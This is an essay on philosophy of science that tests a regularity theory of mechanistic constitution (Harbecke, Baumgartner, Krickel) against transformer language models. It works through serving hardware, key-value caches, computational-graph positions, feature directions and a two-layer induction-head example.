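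In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel takes the phenomenon to be the copying behaviour, from the start of the task to the finished pattern. The eye movements then lie inside it. She argues that assuming this does not beg the question, because being inside is necessary for constitution but not sufficient. This defence is weaker in a regularity theory, because a cause can already satisfy the clauses on minimal sufficiency, so granting that it is inside may concede everything in dispute. Krickel also recognises that her boundary includes too much. The arm movements that drag the blocks across the screen are inside the behaviour and affect it, yet even defenders of extended cognition do not count them as part of the thinking. She concludes that cognition needs a further criterion.

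Harbecke's definition does block the simplest way of redrawing a phenomenon's boundaries. Suppose the region of Mackie's house fire is extended back by an hour to include the short-circuit. By part (b) of the inclusion clause, the mechanism has to fill this longer region, so the companions of the short-circuit must include the burning. But the burning already guarantees that there is a fire with an hour before it, so the short-circuit is redundant and the minimality requirement excludes it. To include it, one has to change the description as well as the region, for instance to an electrical fire from fault to flames, which burning alone does not guarantee.

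This protection excludes too much. In a forward pass, what happens at the last layer already guarantees the prediction, so the first-layer head would be redundant too, even if the researcher had good reasons for choosing the whole pass. The table avoided this problem only because the head was assumed not to be redundant. A regularity theorist who wants to count the head has to treat the stages of a process separately somehow, and that may let the short-circuit back in.

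### Fixing the boundary

One remedy is to fix the boundary before looking for parts. In a realist position of this kind that Kaiser describes, scientists choose which phenomenon to study according to their interests, but once they have specified it well enough, those interests no longer affect what belongs to its mechanism. This prevents people from moving the boundary to keep a favourite component. The rule can't be absolute, though, because findings sometimes give good reasons to move the boundary. Kaiser cites Bechtel and Richardson's view that discoveries about a mechanism can force researchers to redefine the phenomenon. For example, a researcher who began with a single pass might find that the second-layer head reads results stored two sentences earlier, and reasonably decide to study the whole answer instead. The researcher would then have to test every part again against the new phenomenon,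 including those that had already passed the test.

Researchers who fix the boundary early still have to decide where it should go, and they can often do so from the question that prompted the research. Kaiser and Krickel argue that protein synthesis, which seems to have both causal and constitutive explanations, is really two phenomena. Someone who asks why there is now a protein wants the causes of an end result, while someone who asks what happens at each step wants the constituents of a process. Similarly, the first layer is among the causes if the question is "Why did this head attend to the first 'heron'?", but it is a candidate constituent if the question is "How does the model get from the text to the prediction?"

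The wording of a question does not always show where the phenomenon begins and ends. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, says that a scientific explanation typically answers the question "Why did the phenomenon occur?" If the phenomenon is the prediction "heron", the question is about its causes, and every layer is one of them. If the phenomenon is the whole pass, the question could be about the prompt that started the pass or the layers that carried it out. "How did the model answer the question about the lake?" also leaves the boundary unclear. A developer who wants to know why the answer was out of date will probably include the search engine, but one comparing two models that use the same search engine will probably leave it out.

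The remaining option is to accept that the verdict is relative, as Baumgartner and Wilutzky do for cognition. They argue that experiments can show that a process is not a constituent but can never prove that it is one, so researchers have to draw the boundary by weighing virtues such as simplicity and predictive strength. William Bechtel goes further and, according to Kaiser, holds that scientists impose boundaries on nature, partly because many biological processes have no characteristic time scale. Kaiser answers that without real boundaries there would be no mechanisms either, only loose entities and activities. A forward pass has clearer boundaries in time than most biological processes, since the software starts and stops it at definite points.

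The milder kind of relativity seems harmless. Whether Leeds is to the north depends on where one is standing, but the answer for any given position is not a matter of choice. Likewise, two researchers who disagree about whether the search engine is a constituent may only be describing different phenomena. However, "this head is a constituent" is incomplete until someone specifies the phenomenon it is a constituent of. The inclusion condition also cannot settle disputes about the boundary itself, such as the debate over extended cognition.

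### Specifying a behaviour in interpretability

Researchers who study the insides of language models make the same choice whenever they name a behaviour to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the usual contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms misleading at best. Behavioural work can find new phenomena and catalogue which aspects of them need explaining. A catalogue for the completion of repeated phrases might record whether the model still succeeds when the phrase is longer, or when a "grey goose" appears between the two herons.

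The researcher then has to make the behaviour measurable, usually by choosing a set of prompts, a metric and the token position at which to apply it. For the heron, the prompts could be a few hundred passages that contain a two-word phrase and later repeat its first word. The metric could be the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for another plausible word. The position would be the last one in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

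These choices fix the input and the quantity measured at the end, much as Craver and colleagues do for the worm. They leave open whether the phenomenon is the final score, the last layers' work in producing it, or the whole pass. An experimenter who switches off a first-layer head would measure the same fall in the score in all three cases, but whether the head is part of the phenomenon depends on which case holds. Choosing a final position also leaves open whether the model's work at earlier positions belongs to the behaviour.

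The metric raises another difficulty, because Harbecke's clauses require a phenomenon that either occurs or does not, and a difference between two scores comes in degrees. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold, and a head that is needed to reach a high threshold may be redundant for a low one. Experimenters also tend to report averages over many prompts. The inclusion clause concerns particular occurrences, and an average does not occupy a region of space and time, so the researcher has to apply the clause to one prompt at a time.

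A specification without these gaps would be longer but not hard to write. It might say that the phenomenon occurs when the model, in a single pass over the whole prompt, scores "heron" above every other token. It could also say that the phenomenon lasts from when the model reads the first token until it produces the final scores.

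## Deciding where the parts of a transformer are

That specification gives the phenomenon a beginning and an end but no location. Harbecke's condition compares regions of space as well as periods of time, so a researcher also has to say where the heron prediction and each attention head are. A neuroscientist can point to a receptor, but an attention head could be located in the chips that do its arithmetic, at its position in the computational graph, or in the directions in which it changes the residual stream. "Inside the phenomenon" means something different in each case. As before, the verdicts below are inferences from the philosophers' definitions.

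### Chips and clock time

The most literal reading applies the definition unchanged. A forward pass is a physical process on chips in a data centre, so it occupies a region of space-time. A head's activity is inside the pass if its region lies within the pass's region.

The first difficulty is that other people are using the same chips. Servers process requests in batches because a chip works more efficiently when it applies the weights it fetches from memory to many tokens at once. *ChunkAttention* (2024) describes how a server takes the latest token from each of several texts, joins these tokens into a single input and performs the main matrix multiplications on all of them together. In continuous batching, the server can admit a new request between steps, without waiting for the whole batch to finish. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) calls this the standard method in all modern serving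 systems. So while a model predicts "heron" for one user, the same chips are probably also working on another user's tax question. Any region that includes the whole forward pass for "heron" will also include much of the computation for the tax question.

This alone would be harmless, like the air conditioning in Baumgartner and Casini's car. The minimal sufficiency requirement should exclude the tax question, because the model would have predicted "heron" without it.

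Usually it does, but rounding causes exceptions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which the software chooses partly by batch size. As *CoRun* (2026) notes, the same token can therefore get slightly different numbers when it runs alongside different requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first one at a time and then in batches, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first difference, the two texts quickly diverged. Gond and colleagues trace the differences to the order of addition. The content of the other requests has no effect, and they describe the computation at each token position as "functionally independent".

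Suppose that "heron" and "goose" are nearly tied, and that the model predicts "heron" in a batch of thirty-two but would have predicted "goose" if the request had run alone. The presence of the other thirty-one requests is then a nonredundant part of what guaranteed the prediction, and they ran in the same place at the same time. On the literal reading, the tax question could therefore help constitute the completion of a phrase about a bird, which is surely wrong. A researcher can avoid the case by running one request at a time or by padding batches to a fixed shape, as *CoRun* does, or can treat batch size as background, as Mackie treated the surroundings of a house. But none of these remedies uses the tax question's location to exclude it.

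### One layer on several chips

Large models do not fit on one device, so engineers divide them. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, explain how to split a single layer. A feed-forward unit multiplies its input x by a matrix A, applies a simple function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix B. If one device takes half the columns of A and the matching rows of B, and another device takes the rest, the output is

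g(xA)B = g(xA₁)B₁ + g(xA₂)B₂.

Each device computes one term, and a communication step adds the two. Attention is even easier to divide, because different devices can run different heads. Narayanan and colleagues describe this division for training, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it for today's reasoning models. Engineers can also assign whole layers to different devices. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' schedules, the first device runs layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the second runs layers 3, 4, 11 and 12.

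Locating the pass on a single chip therefore leaves out some of the heads. The pass could instead occupy a scattered region that covers every device involved, which Harbecke's mereology permits because any regions have a fusion. But the devices are also serving other requests, so the researcher needs to know which microseconds on each device to include. The only way to find out is to list the operations that belong to the pass and look up where each one ran, so the researcher has to decide what is inside the pass without using location.

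In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which the major parts of an algorithm have their own dedicated hardware. Human brains have a fair amount of it, since the visual cortex, for example, processes vision year after year. Ordinary AI servers have very little, because the same processor cores may handle different layers and different users' requests in rapid succession, and parts of one response may run on different processors.

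Harbecke's definition still applies, because his types of activity are sets of regions, and those regions need not be on the same chip each time. But location loses most of its practical value. Anatomists could find the hippocampus before anyone knew what it did, whereas an attention head can be located on a chip only from a record of what the software did there.

Shiller also discusses a 1996 proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers, who was responding to the worry that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation. Chalmers suggested requiring a distinct physical region for each part of the computation. He called this only the easiest solution, because he was reluctant to exclude systems that people would otherwise regard as computing. A language model on a shared server seems to be one of those systems.

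### Results stored from an earlier pass

For each token, every attention head computes a key, which later positions use to determine how much to attend to that token, and a value, which carries the information they receive if they do. The model stores these keys and values in what engineers call the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens as it writes. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), this cache can grow to tens of gigabytes and take up more of the chips' memory than anything else.

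Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. In decode, it writes one token at a time, and each step reads the entire cache and adds an entry for the newest token. A model like Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value, with 2 bytes per number. One token therefore takes up

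2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. If "heron" is a single token, it leaves behind about 164,000 numbers, and every later step of the answer reads them.

On the literal reading, the later pass includes the step that reads these numbers from memory, but not a first-layer head's work in computing them, because that work ended before the pass began. This distinction is reasonable, and it agrees with the earlier verdict that the pass over the first "heron" is a cause of the pass that predicts the second. The model's weights are also in memory during the later pass, though they are closer to standing conditions than to activities.

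The verdict is harder to accept when the cache outlasts the request. Li and colleagues explain that requests with the same beginning can share stored entries. One system, SGLang, finds the longest stored beginning that matches a new request and computes only the rest. Suppose two people send the same passage about the lake, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. The model works through the whole passage for the first request, but for the second, the server may already have stored entries for all but the end. The prediction is the same, and so are the numbers behind it, apart from rounding. Yet the first-layer head's work on the first "heron" falls inside the morning's phenomenon and hours before the afternoon's. That is a correct record of the day's events, but an explanation of how the model completes repeated phrases should not depend on what the server happened to keep.

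The physical location of the stored numbers is no better a guide than their timing. Some systems run prefill and decode on separate machines, and some move entries out to ordinary memory or disk. *Tangram* (2026) describes a common layout in which one block of memory holds the keys and values of a few consecutive tokens for all layers and heads, so neighbouring entries in memory can come from the first and last layers of the network.

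The literal reading therefore admits other people's requests and can exclude part of the computation that produced the prediction. The exclusions are the more serious problem, because minimal sufficiency can usually remove something that inclusion wrongly admits, but nothing in the theory can restore a part that a necessary condition has excluded.

### Layer and token position

The computational graph also gives each operation a location. For an attention head's operations, this consists of the layer, the token position, and a label that distinguishes the head from others in the same layer. A phenomenon can then be a set of operations, such as everything the model computes across all layers for the tokens of the heron passage. An activity is inside the phenomenon if all its operations belong to that set.

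This avoids the difficulties with hardware. No arrow connects the tax question to the heron passage, so the tax question's operations are outside the computation on the heron passage. Moving half a layer to another device changes no arrows. A first-layer key for "heron" has the same address whether the server computed it this morning or just now.

Harbecke's argument about boundaries also holds here. Non-empty sets of operations obey all the principles of General Extensional Mereology. The fusion of several sets is their union, and if one set is not part of another, it contains an operation that the other lacks. So a complete mechanism and its phenomenon must contain exactly the same operations. However, the union of two subgraphs can lack the arrows that run between them, and if the phenomenon included those arrows, it would extend beyond its mechanism. Counting each arrow as part of the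 operation it leads into solves this problem.

The graph reading also fits how writers on interpretability already talk about parts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a mechanism as a connected structure that a directed graph of components can represent. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the functional components of a network need not be units that its designers specified. Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit is made up of neurons in five early layers and involves about 50,000 parameters. Training produced it, and nothing in the architecture marks it off from the rest of the network. It has no obvious place on a chip, but in the graph it is the set of those neurons' operations.

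In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) lists neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as possible components of a network. Neurons, layers and circuits are sets of operations. An activation pattern is how some operations turn out on a particular input, and it is much less clear what could be part of it.

### Layer order is not clock order

The order of a transformer's layers only shows which operations can use which results, so it does not justify treating layer as time and token position as space. When a model processes a given text, a head at layer ℓ and position t can depend on a head at layer k and position s only if k < ℓ and s ≤ t. If neither of two heads can depend on the other, the hardware can run either one first.

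Many current servers use this freedom to process a long prompt in chunks over successive steps, so that one long request does not delay the others. The table shows two schedules for a four-token prompt in a two-layer model.

| Moment | Whole prompt at once | Prompt in two chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 1, positions 1 to 4 | layer 1, positions 1 and 2 |
| 2 | layer 2, positions 1 to 4 | layer 2, positions 1 and 2 |
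| 3 | finished | layer 1, positions 3 and 4 |
| 4 | finished | layer 2, positions 3 and 4 |

When a prompt is processed in two chunks, layer 2 finishes the first half before layer 1 starts on the second. The results are the same as without chunks, up to rounding, because both schedules run each operation after the ones it depends on. But each chunk is a separate forward pass, so "a single pass over the whole prompt" describes a phenomenon that occurs only on the schedule without chunks. A researcher who wants the same verdict for both schedules should specify the layers and positions instead.

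If the model writes the text itself, the graph has more arrows, because the final scores at one position determine the next token. Layer 2 at position 2 is then upstream of layer 1 at position 3, and the hardware has to run them in that order. So the same words can have different graphs depending on who wrote them. Unlike the difference between the two schedules, this one is worth keeping, because different scores could have changed the later text if the model was writing it, but not if a user pasted it in.

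### What graph position gives up

Place and time are independent of claims about what causes what. Position in a graph is less independent of them, because the arrows show possible causal influence. If a researcher defined the phenomenon as everything upstream of the final score, a part would be inside the phenomenon exactly when it could affect the score, so the inclusion condition would exclude no causes within the network.

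Some of the independence remains if the researcher fixes the phenomenon by its coordinates, which anyone can read from the model's code before running an experiment. The arrows also show only what could make a difference. On a given prompt, many of them carry nothing that matters, so researchers need experiments to find out which operations the prediction depends on.

Keeping these questions apart helps with a complaint in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) that many studies seem to equate mechanistic explanation with localising components that affect a behaviour. "Localising" here means finding which component has an effect, since each component's position in the network is already known. A successful search therefore gives evidence about the regularity clauses, but whether the component is inside the phenomenon depends on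 where the researcher drew the phenomenon's boundary.

The graph also omits sizes and durations. It leaves a set of operations, and their number depends on who draws the graph. One diagram may show an attention head as a single operation, while another shows its keys, values and output separately. The equation for the split layer likewise presents one feed-forward unit as a sum of two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues against assuming that a network has one true decomposition, and recommends judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Kästner and Crook, who are somewhat less pluralist, treat decomposability as a matter of degree, to be settled for each network through research. The choice of decomposition causes problems for the inclusion condition only when a coarse diagram has an operation that lies partly inside the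 phenomenon and partly outside it. Dividing an operation that is wholly inside produces smaller operations that are also inside.

A more serious problem is that a graph position can recur. "Layer 1, head 3, position 12" applies to every text of at least twelve tokens, but Harbecke's clause is about particular occurrences. The address therefore has to include the run, and even then addresses and physical events do not always match one to one. A server that runs short of memory may discard a request's cache and compute it again later, so the same address refers to two physical events. If two users share a cache, an event can also have more than one address.

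Philosophers who study the minds of AI systems have met the same counting problem. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers clusters of chips that interweave the computations for many chat responses. He argues that if such computations gave rise to consciousness, it would be coherent to say either that many minds share a cluster or that it holds at most one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, which is neither the abstract model nor an instance of the hardware.

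The answer matters much less here. We can count a run as the processing of one user's text, from the first token to the final scores, however the server schedules it. The morning's work on "heron" then belongs to the afternoon's run as well, because the afternoon's prediction uses the results. Two runs that share an event overlap, so by Lewis's restriction neither causes the other. This seems right, since the shared work is the only thing from the morning that affects the afternoon's prediction.

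### Features as directions

Heads and layers have definite positions in the graph, but researchers often want to explain behaviour in terms of features, which are harder to locate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that "feature" can mean either something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or whatever represents it inside the model. Only the latter could be part of a forward pass. Early work on image models suggested that single neurons might be these representations. Many researchers now think that models store features in superposition, with each feature a direction that involves many neurons and is almost at right angles to the directions of other features.

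If there are only two neurons, their activations a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates of a point in a plane. A feature is then a line through the origin, and the position of the point along that line shows how active the feature is. This suggests another way to understand "inside", in which one subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) is part of another if the second contains it. Kästner and Crook include such subspaces among the structures that researchers may need to describe.

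This notion of parthood breaks the rules Harbecke assumes. Let H be the horizontal axis, V the vertical axis, and D the diagonal line through (1,1).

1. Since (1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1), every point on D is a sum of a point on H and a point on V. D therefore lies in the span of H and V, which is the whole plane.
2. In standard mereology, whatever overlaps a fusion overlaps one of its members. If the plane is the fusion of H and V, then D, which is part of the plane, must overlap H or V.
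3. A point on D has the form (s,s), and a point on H has the form (t,0). They are equal only if both are (0,0). The same goes for V.
4. The zero vector cannot count as a shared part. It belongs to every subspace, so everything would overlap everything else, including H and V.
5. D therefore overlaps neither axis, and the plane is not their fusion. No other subspace could be, because a fusion would have to contain both axes, and only the plane does.

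Only the principle that guarantees a fusion for any collection fails for subspaces, so a defender might replace "fusion" with "span" in Harbecke's clause. His argument that the complete mechanism and the phenomenon coincide would still work, because if the phenomenon's subspace contains the parts, it contains their span, and part (b) of the clause gives the converse inclusion.

But overlap would then no longer show which parts are distinct. If two people divide a field in different ways, every plot in one division overlaps a plot in the other. The plane can be divided into H and V, or into D and the other diagonal, yet no line in one division overlaps a line in the other. H and D would therefore count as distinct under Lewis's restriction, which would not rule out one causing the other. Yet neuron 1 does not cause the activity along D, which is (a₁ + a₂)/√2. If the activations are 3 and 1,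 that activity is about 2.83, and if neuron 1 rises to 5, it becomes about 4.24. No process has to carry the change from the neuron to the feature, just as none has to carry a pupil's growth to the average height of the class.

Superposition adds a further difficulty. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, any two of them span the plane, so each lies in the span of the other two whether or not it is related to the behaviour in question. Large models have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and barely interfere with one another. But once features outnumber dimensions, some must lie in the span of others.

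One could instead locate a feature in the set of neurons it uses. Sets obey standard mereology, and the diagonal would overlap both axes because it uses both neurons. But if most features use most of the neurons, they are in nearly the same place, and we cannot tell them apart by inclusion.

It seems better to treat strong activity along a direction as a property of a place than to treat the direction as a place. In Harbecke's framework, an activity is a property of a region. The nearest equivalent of a region is the residual stream at a given layer and token position, which can have the property of being strongly active along a direction. Two features that are active at the same layer and position then have exactly the same location. By Lewis's restriction, neither causes the other there, though either may affect features in later layers. We have to use the regularity clauses to determine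 which of them the prediction depends on.

Those clauses can only test features that someone has already picked out, and researchers have no agreed way to pick them out. They often use sparse autoencoders, which search activations for feature directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports that the number of features found this way depends on the experimenter's choices, with no principled basis for preferring one result. The inclusion condition cannot provide that basis, because all the candidates at one point in the residual stream have the same location.

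## Applying the condition to a two-layer transformer

In a small model, positions in the graph are definite enough to check every clause of Harbecke's definition by hand. The example here is a two-layer transformer that receives four tokens, A B C A, and predicts B, the token that followed the first A. The letters A, B and C now stand for tokens, not terms in Mackie's formula. Two layers and four positions give eight cells, and (1,2) is the cell for layer 1 at position 2. The phenomenon is the completion, which occurs when the model scores B above every other token after the last A. The philosophers do not discuss such a case, so the verdicts are again inferences from their definitions.

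### Induction heads

Small transformers complete phrases in this way with two attention heads in different layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that Elhage and colleagues discovered the previous-token head in 2021, in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. This head copies information about each token to the next position, and an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. In a model this small, the two heads together are sufficient for the behaviour.

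Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model with one head per layer and no feed-forward units, and could read the mechanism off its weights. They explain that one layer is not enough because the starting vectors of B and the second A have nothing in common, so no head can match them until an earlier layer has added information about the first A at B's position. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same order in another small model, where the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads at the point in training when the error dropped.

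The role of induction heads in large models is less clear. According to Muşat and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. But *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve models by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. Function-vector heads carry information about the task shown in the prompt's examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that both kinds of head help models use context, and that removing induction heads does more damage at later tokens in the text.

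No small group of heads seems indispensable in larger models, even for plain repetition. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the advantage the models gained from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. The smallest loss was in GPT-2-large, which has 720 heads. The two-layer example therefore serves to test the definition, not to describe a current language model.

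### Three heads and three boundaries

In the example, the previous-token head P acts at (1,2). It attends to position 1 and adds a mark to the residual stream at position 2, recording that the preceding token was A. If b is the starting vector for B and m(A) is the mark, the stream at position 2 becomes

b + m(A).

The same head marks position 3 as following B and position 4 as following C, but "P" refers only to its activity at position 2. The induction head I acts at (2,4), where the current token is A. Only position 2 is marked as following A, so I attends to it, copies B and raises B's score. A third head, D, acts at (1,3), but no later operation reads its output.

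| | Position 1: A | Position 2: B | Position 3: C | Position 4: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | | | | I copies B |
| Layer 1 | | P marks "after A" | D writes something unread | |

The grid simplifies by assigning all of I's work on the prediction to (2,4). In an ordinary transformer, an induction head also computes a key and a value at position 2, so part of its work belongs to (2,2). Muşat and colleagues avoid this in their simplified model by merging the query and key matrices and omitting the value matrix, and the example does the same.

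The table gives the verdict on each head under three boundaries.

| Boundary of the phenomenon | P | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cells | inside, candidate constituent | inside, candidate constituent | inside, but makes no difference |
| Layer 2 only | outside, cause | inside, candidate constituent | outside, not a cause |
| Cell (2,4) only | outside, cause | inside, candidate constituent | outside, not a cause |

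As with the heron, experiments on the heads cannot distinguish between these rows. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt met this limit in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, when they wrote a program that builds models of mechanisms from tables of presence and absence. They first gave CNA, an existing program for finding causes, a table covering two levels of a mechanism. CNA returned 160 models, none of which distinguished constitution from causation. Their own program can make the distinction only because the user specifies which factors belong to which level.

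### Four runs

Head P counts as active when it adds the mark for A at position 2, and head I counts as active when it attends to position 2 and copies B. An experimenter can remove either head's contribution, and can also restore head I's contribution by writing into (2,4) what head I wrote there on the intact run.

| Run | P | I | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intact | active | active | yes |
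| 2. P removed | inactive | inactive | no |
| 3. I removed | active | inactive | no |
| 4. P removed, I's activity restored | inactive | active | yes |

In run 2, I becomes inactive without the experimenter acting on it directly, because position 2 no longer has a mark for it to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a similar experiment on masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the context on both sides. These models have both a previous-token head and a next-token head in their first layer. In a representative run, removing either one lowered the induction score far more than removing any other first-layer head.

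Across the four runs, the completion occurs exactly when I is active. P and I together are sufficient for it, but so is I alone, so P is redundant and the pair is not minimally sufficient. If we take the table at face value, P is not a constituent, even when the phenomenon covers all eight cells. The same difficulty arose when the last layer's work made a first-layer head redundant, and run 4 shows it in an experiment.

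Harbecke anticipated such a case. He imagines that an experimenter blocks an early factor in a causal chain and then "repairs" the chain by bringing about a later factor directly. The early factor now makes no difference to the behaviour, although by hypothesis it is a constituent. In his view, this happens because neuroscientists usually detect a phenomenon only through its behavioural output, which the repair restores. If they could observe the phenomenon itself, he says, the problem would not arise.

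This explanation does not apply to a transformer, where an experimenter can record the contents of all eight cells. Whether the completion occurs in run 4 depends on what "completion" means. If it means only that B gets the highest score, the completion occurs, and P was not necessary for it. If it means that the model reaches B by its usual route, the completion does not occur, but then P is necessary by definition. Examining the network more closely will not settle which meaning to use.

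### Testing one stage at a time

Harbecke's remedy, which he also presents in *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors* (2018), restricts which factors an experimenter tests together. A set of factors satisfies independent instantiability if none of them is a causal descendant of another. Such a set is a mechanism slice if it contains only parts of one mechanism. The method compares cases only within these sets.

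P and I do not form such a set, because I's activity depends on P's. Each must therefore go into a separate test. D can join either, since it neither affects P or I nor depends on them. This gives two sets, and the method requires all four combinations of presence and absence in each:

- {P, D}: the completion occurs in the two cases where P is active and fails in the two where it is not. D makes no difference. The experimenter leaves I free to respond to P.
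- {I, D}: the completion occurs in the two cases where I is active and fails in the two where it is not. D again makes no difference.

The method keeps P and I and excludes D. It does not use run 4, because that run sets P and I separately in a single test.

P belongs to a minimally sufficient condition if its companions are chosen with care, so Harbecke has not simply thrown out the inconvenient run. If P's companion is a second-layer head in working order, rather than that head's activity, the two together guarantee the completion. Run 2 shows that the working head is not enough without P, so P, though redundant once I has acted, is not redundant when I is only ready to act. Run 3 shows that P is not enough without the working head.

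Under the clause about alternatives, P needs its own list of conditions. A list that contains I's activity already covers every run in which the completion occurs, so P's condition would be redundant there. On P's list, the alternative to "P and a working second-layer head" is the experimenter's restoration of I in run 4, and both entries are needed. Harbecke writes a separate list for each slice, which his definition allows because it requires only that some suitable list exist. He also accepts that all the constituents together do not form a minimally sufficient condition. Mierau and colleagues similarly say that each stage of a mechanism is minimally sufficient for the phenomenon.

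Critics object that the method requires prior causal knowledge of which factors depend on which. Harbecke replies that it requires only knowing which factors are independent, but he concedes that his theory provides no way of finding this out. A transformer's architecture provides much of this information. Heads in one layer cannot affect each other during a pass over a given text, so they always satisfy independent instantiability. Putting D in a set with I requires an experiment showing that I did not use D's output, because the architecture allows a head at (2,4) to do so.

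### Irrelevant chains and dead ends

Harbecke tests his method on two arrangements that he thinks could make it give the wrong result. One is a pair of causal chains that run through the same region, only one of which is relevant to the phenomenon. D is the shortest possible irrelevant chain. If a head at (2,3) read what D wrote and passed nothing on, the chain would have two links, and removing either one would not change the completion.

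The other arrangement contains a dead end, a factor that a constituent causes but that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. In Harbecke's diagram, one factor has two effects, only one of which leads to the behaviour. We can build a dead end into the transformer by replacing the reader of D at (2,3) with a head E that reads P's mark at position 2. E writes to the residual stream at position 3, but the transformer has no third layer to carry the result to position 4.

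Dead ends are harder to detect than irrelevant chains. When the experimenter removes P, the activity of both E and I disappears, along with the completion. Comparing only runs 1 and 2 therefore gives as much reason to count E as to count I. Harbecke's method puts E and I in one set, since neither depends on the other, and varies them separately. The completion then changes with I but not with E. The test works only if the experimenter changes E and I directly and not through P, their common cause, a proviso Harbecke makes in a footnote.

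When the phenomenon covers all eight cells, only the regularity clauses, not location, can exclude D or E, as with the air conditioning in Baumgartner and Casini's example of a car.

### Cells that nothing can fill

With the slices, the minimality requirement no longer excludes P, but P must still satisfy the inclusion clause. Part (b) of that clause requires a constituent and its companions to fill the phenomenon's whole region. P and I occupy two of the eight cells. Something nonredundant would have to occupy the other six, because minimality excludes anything the completion does not need.

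The two requirements cannot both hold in three of those cells. Layer 2 is the last layer, so the outputs at (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3) affect only the predictions after the first, second and third tokens and never reach position 4. No activity in these cells could be needed for the completion, so no minimally sufficient condition can include activity there. With the eight-cell boundary, nothing satisfies Harbecke's full definition, so the completion has no constituents even though it occurs.

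A larger model has the same problem, because every transformer has a last layer. A researcher who studies a whole forward pass but measures only the final prediction will always include last-layer computation at earlier positions that does not affect that prediction. Drawing the diagram more finely does not help much, because the last layer's keys and values at those positions would count as relevant but the rest of its computation there would not.

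Someone could fill the region by treating everything that happens in all eight cells as a single factor. That factor would be sufficient for the completion, and there would be no other factors to drop. But it would include D and mix relevant and irrelevant activity in the way Lewis warned about.

A more interesting proposal is to count the idle cells' non-interference, much as Mackie's condition for the house fire included the absence of a sprinkler. A strong enough signal from (1,1), (1,3) or (1,4) could have drawn I's attention elsewhere or outweighed the score for B, so P and a working second-layer head guarantee the completion only if those cells do not interfere. Their non-interference is then a nonredundant companion of P, and it fills the three cells. It cannot fill the three last-layer cells, which have no way to interfere, so the proposal works only if the researcher first restricts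 the phenomenon to the five cells that can affect the final score. It also makes every instance of non-interference a constituent, including D's, though most people would rather treat non-interference as background.

### Trimming the phenomenon

If the idle cells cause the trouble, we could remove them, so that the completion occupies only (1,2) and (2,4). Harbecke's remark about learning that extends outside the rat seems to support this, since it suggests that a phenomenon should not include places where nothing relevant happens.

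This procedure may be circular. The researcher finds out which cells matter, defines the phenomenon as those cells, and then reports that everything that matters lies inside the phenomenon, so the inclusion clause could not have failed. If the researcher had started with a larger graph that included an earlier pass, the same procedure would have made that pass's relevant work constituents too. The original choice of eight cells determined what could count as a constituent, and trimming only hid that choice.

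Trimming still makes a claim that could turn out false. Someone who trims on the basis of A B C A can describe the two cells by role, as layer 1 at the token after the earlier A and layer 2 at the final A. For the input A B C D E A, that description picks out (1,2) and (2,6). If other cells turned out to perform the relevant computation on the longer input, the trimmed boundary would be wrong. Trying the longer input is therefore a good check on a hypothesis about where the computation takes place. But that hypothesis concerns regularities, so a successful check does not give the inclusion clause any independent force.

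Even if trimming is legitimate, it does not fully satisfy part (b). P still passes, because its companion, the second-layer head in working order, can fill (2,4). But I's activity guarantees the completion by itself, so anything at (1,2) is redundant. No minimally sufficient condition that contains I can therefore fill the two-cell region, and I fails. The definition then gives the wrong result, since it counts P, which prepares the answer, but excludes I, which delivers it.

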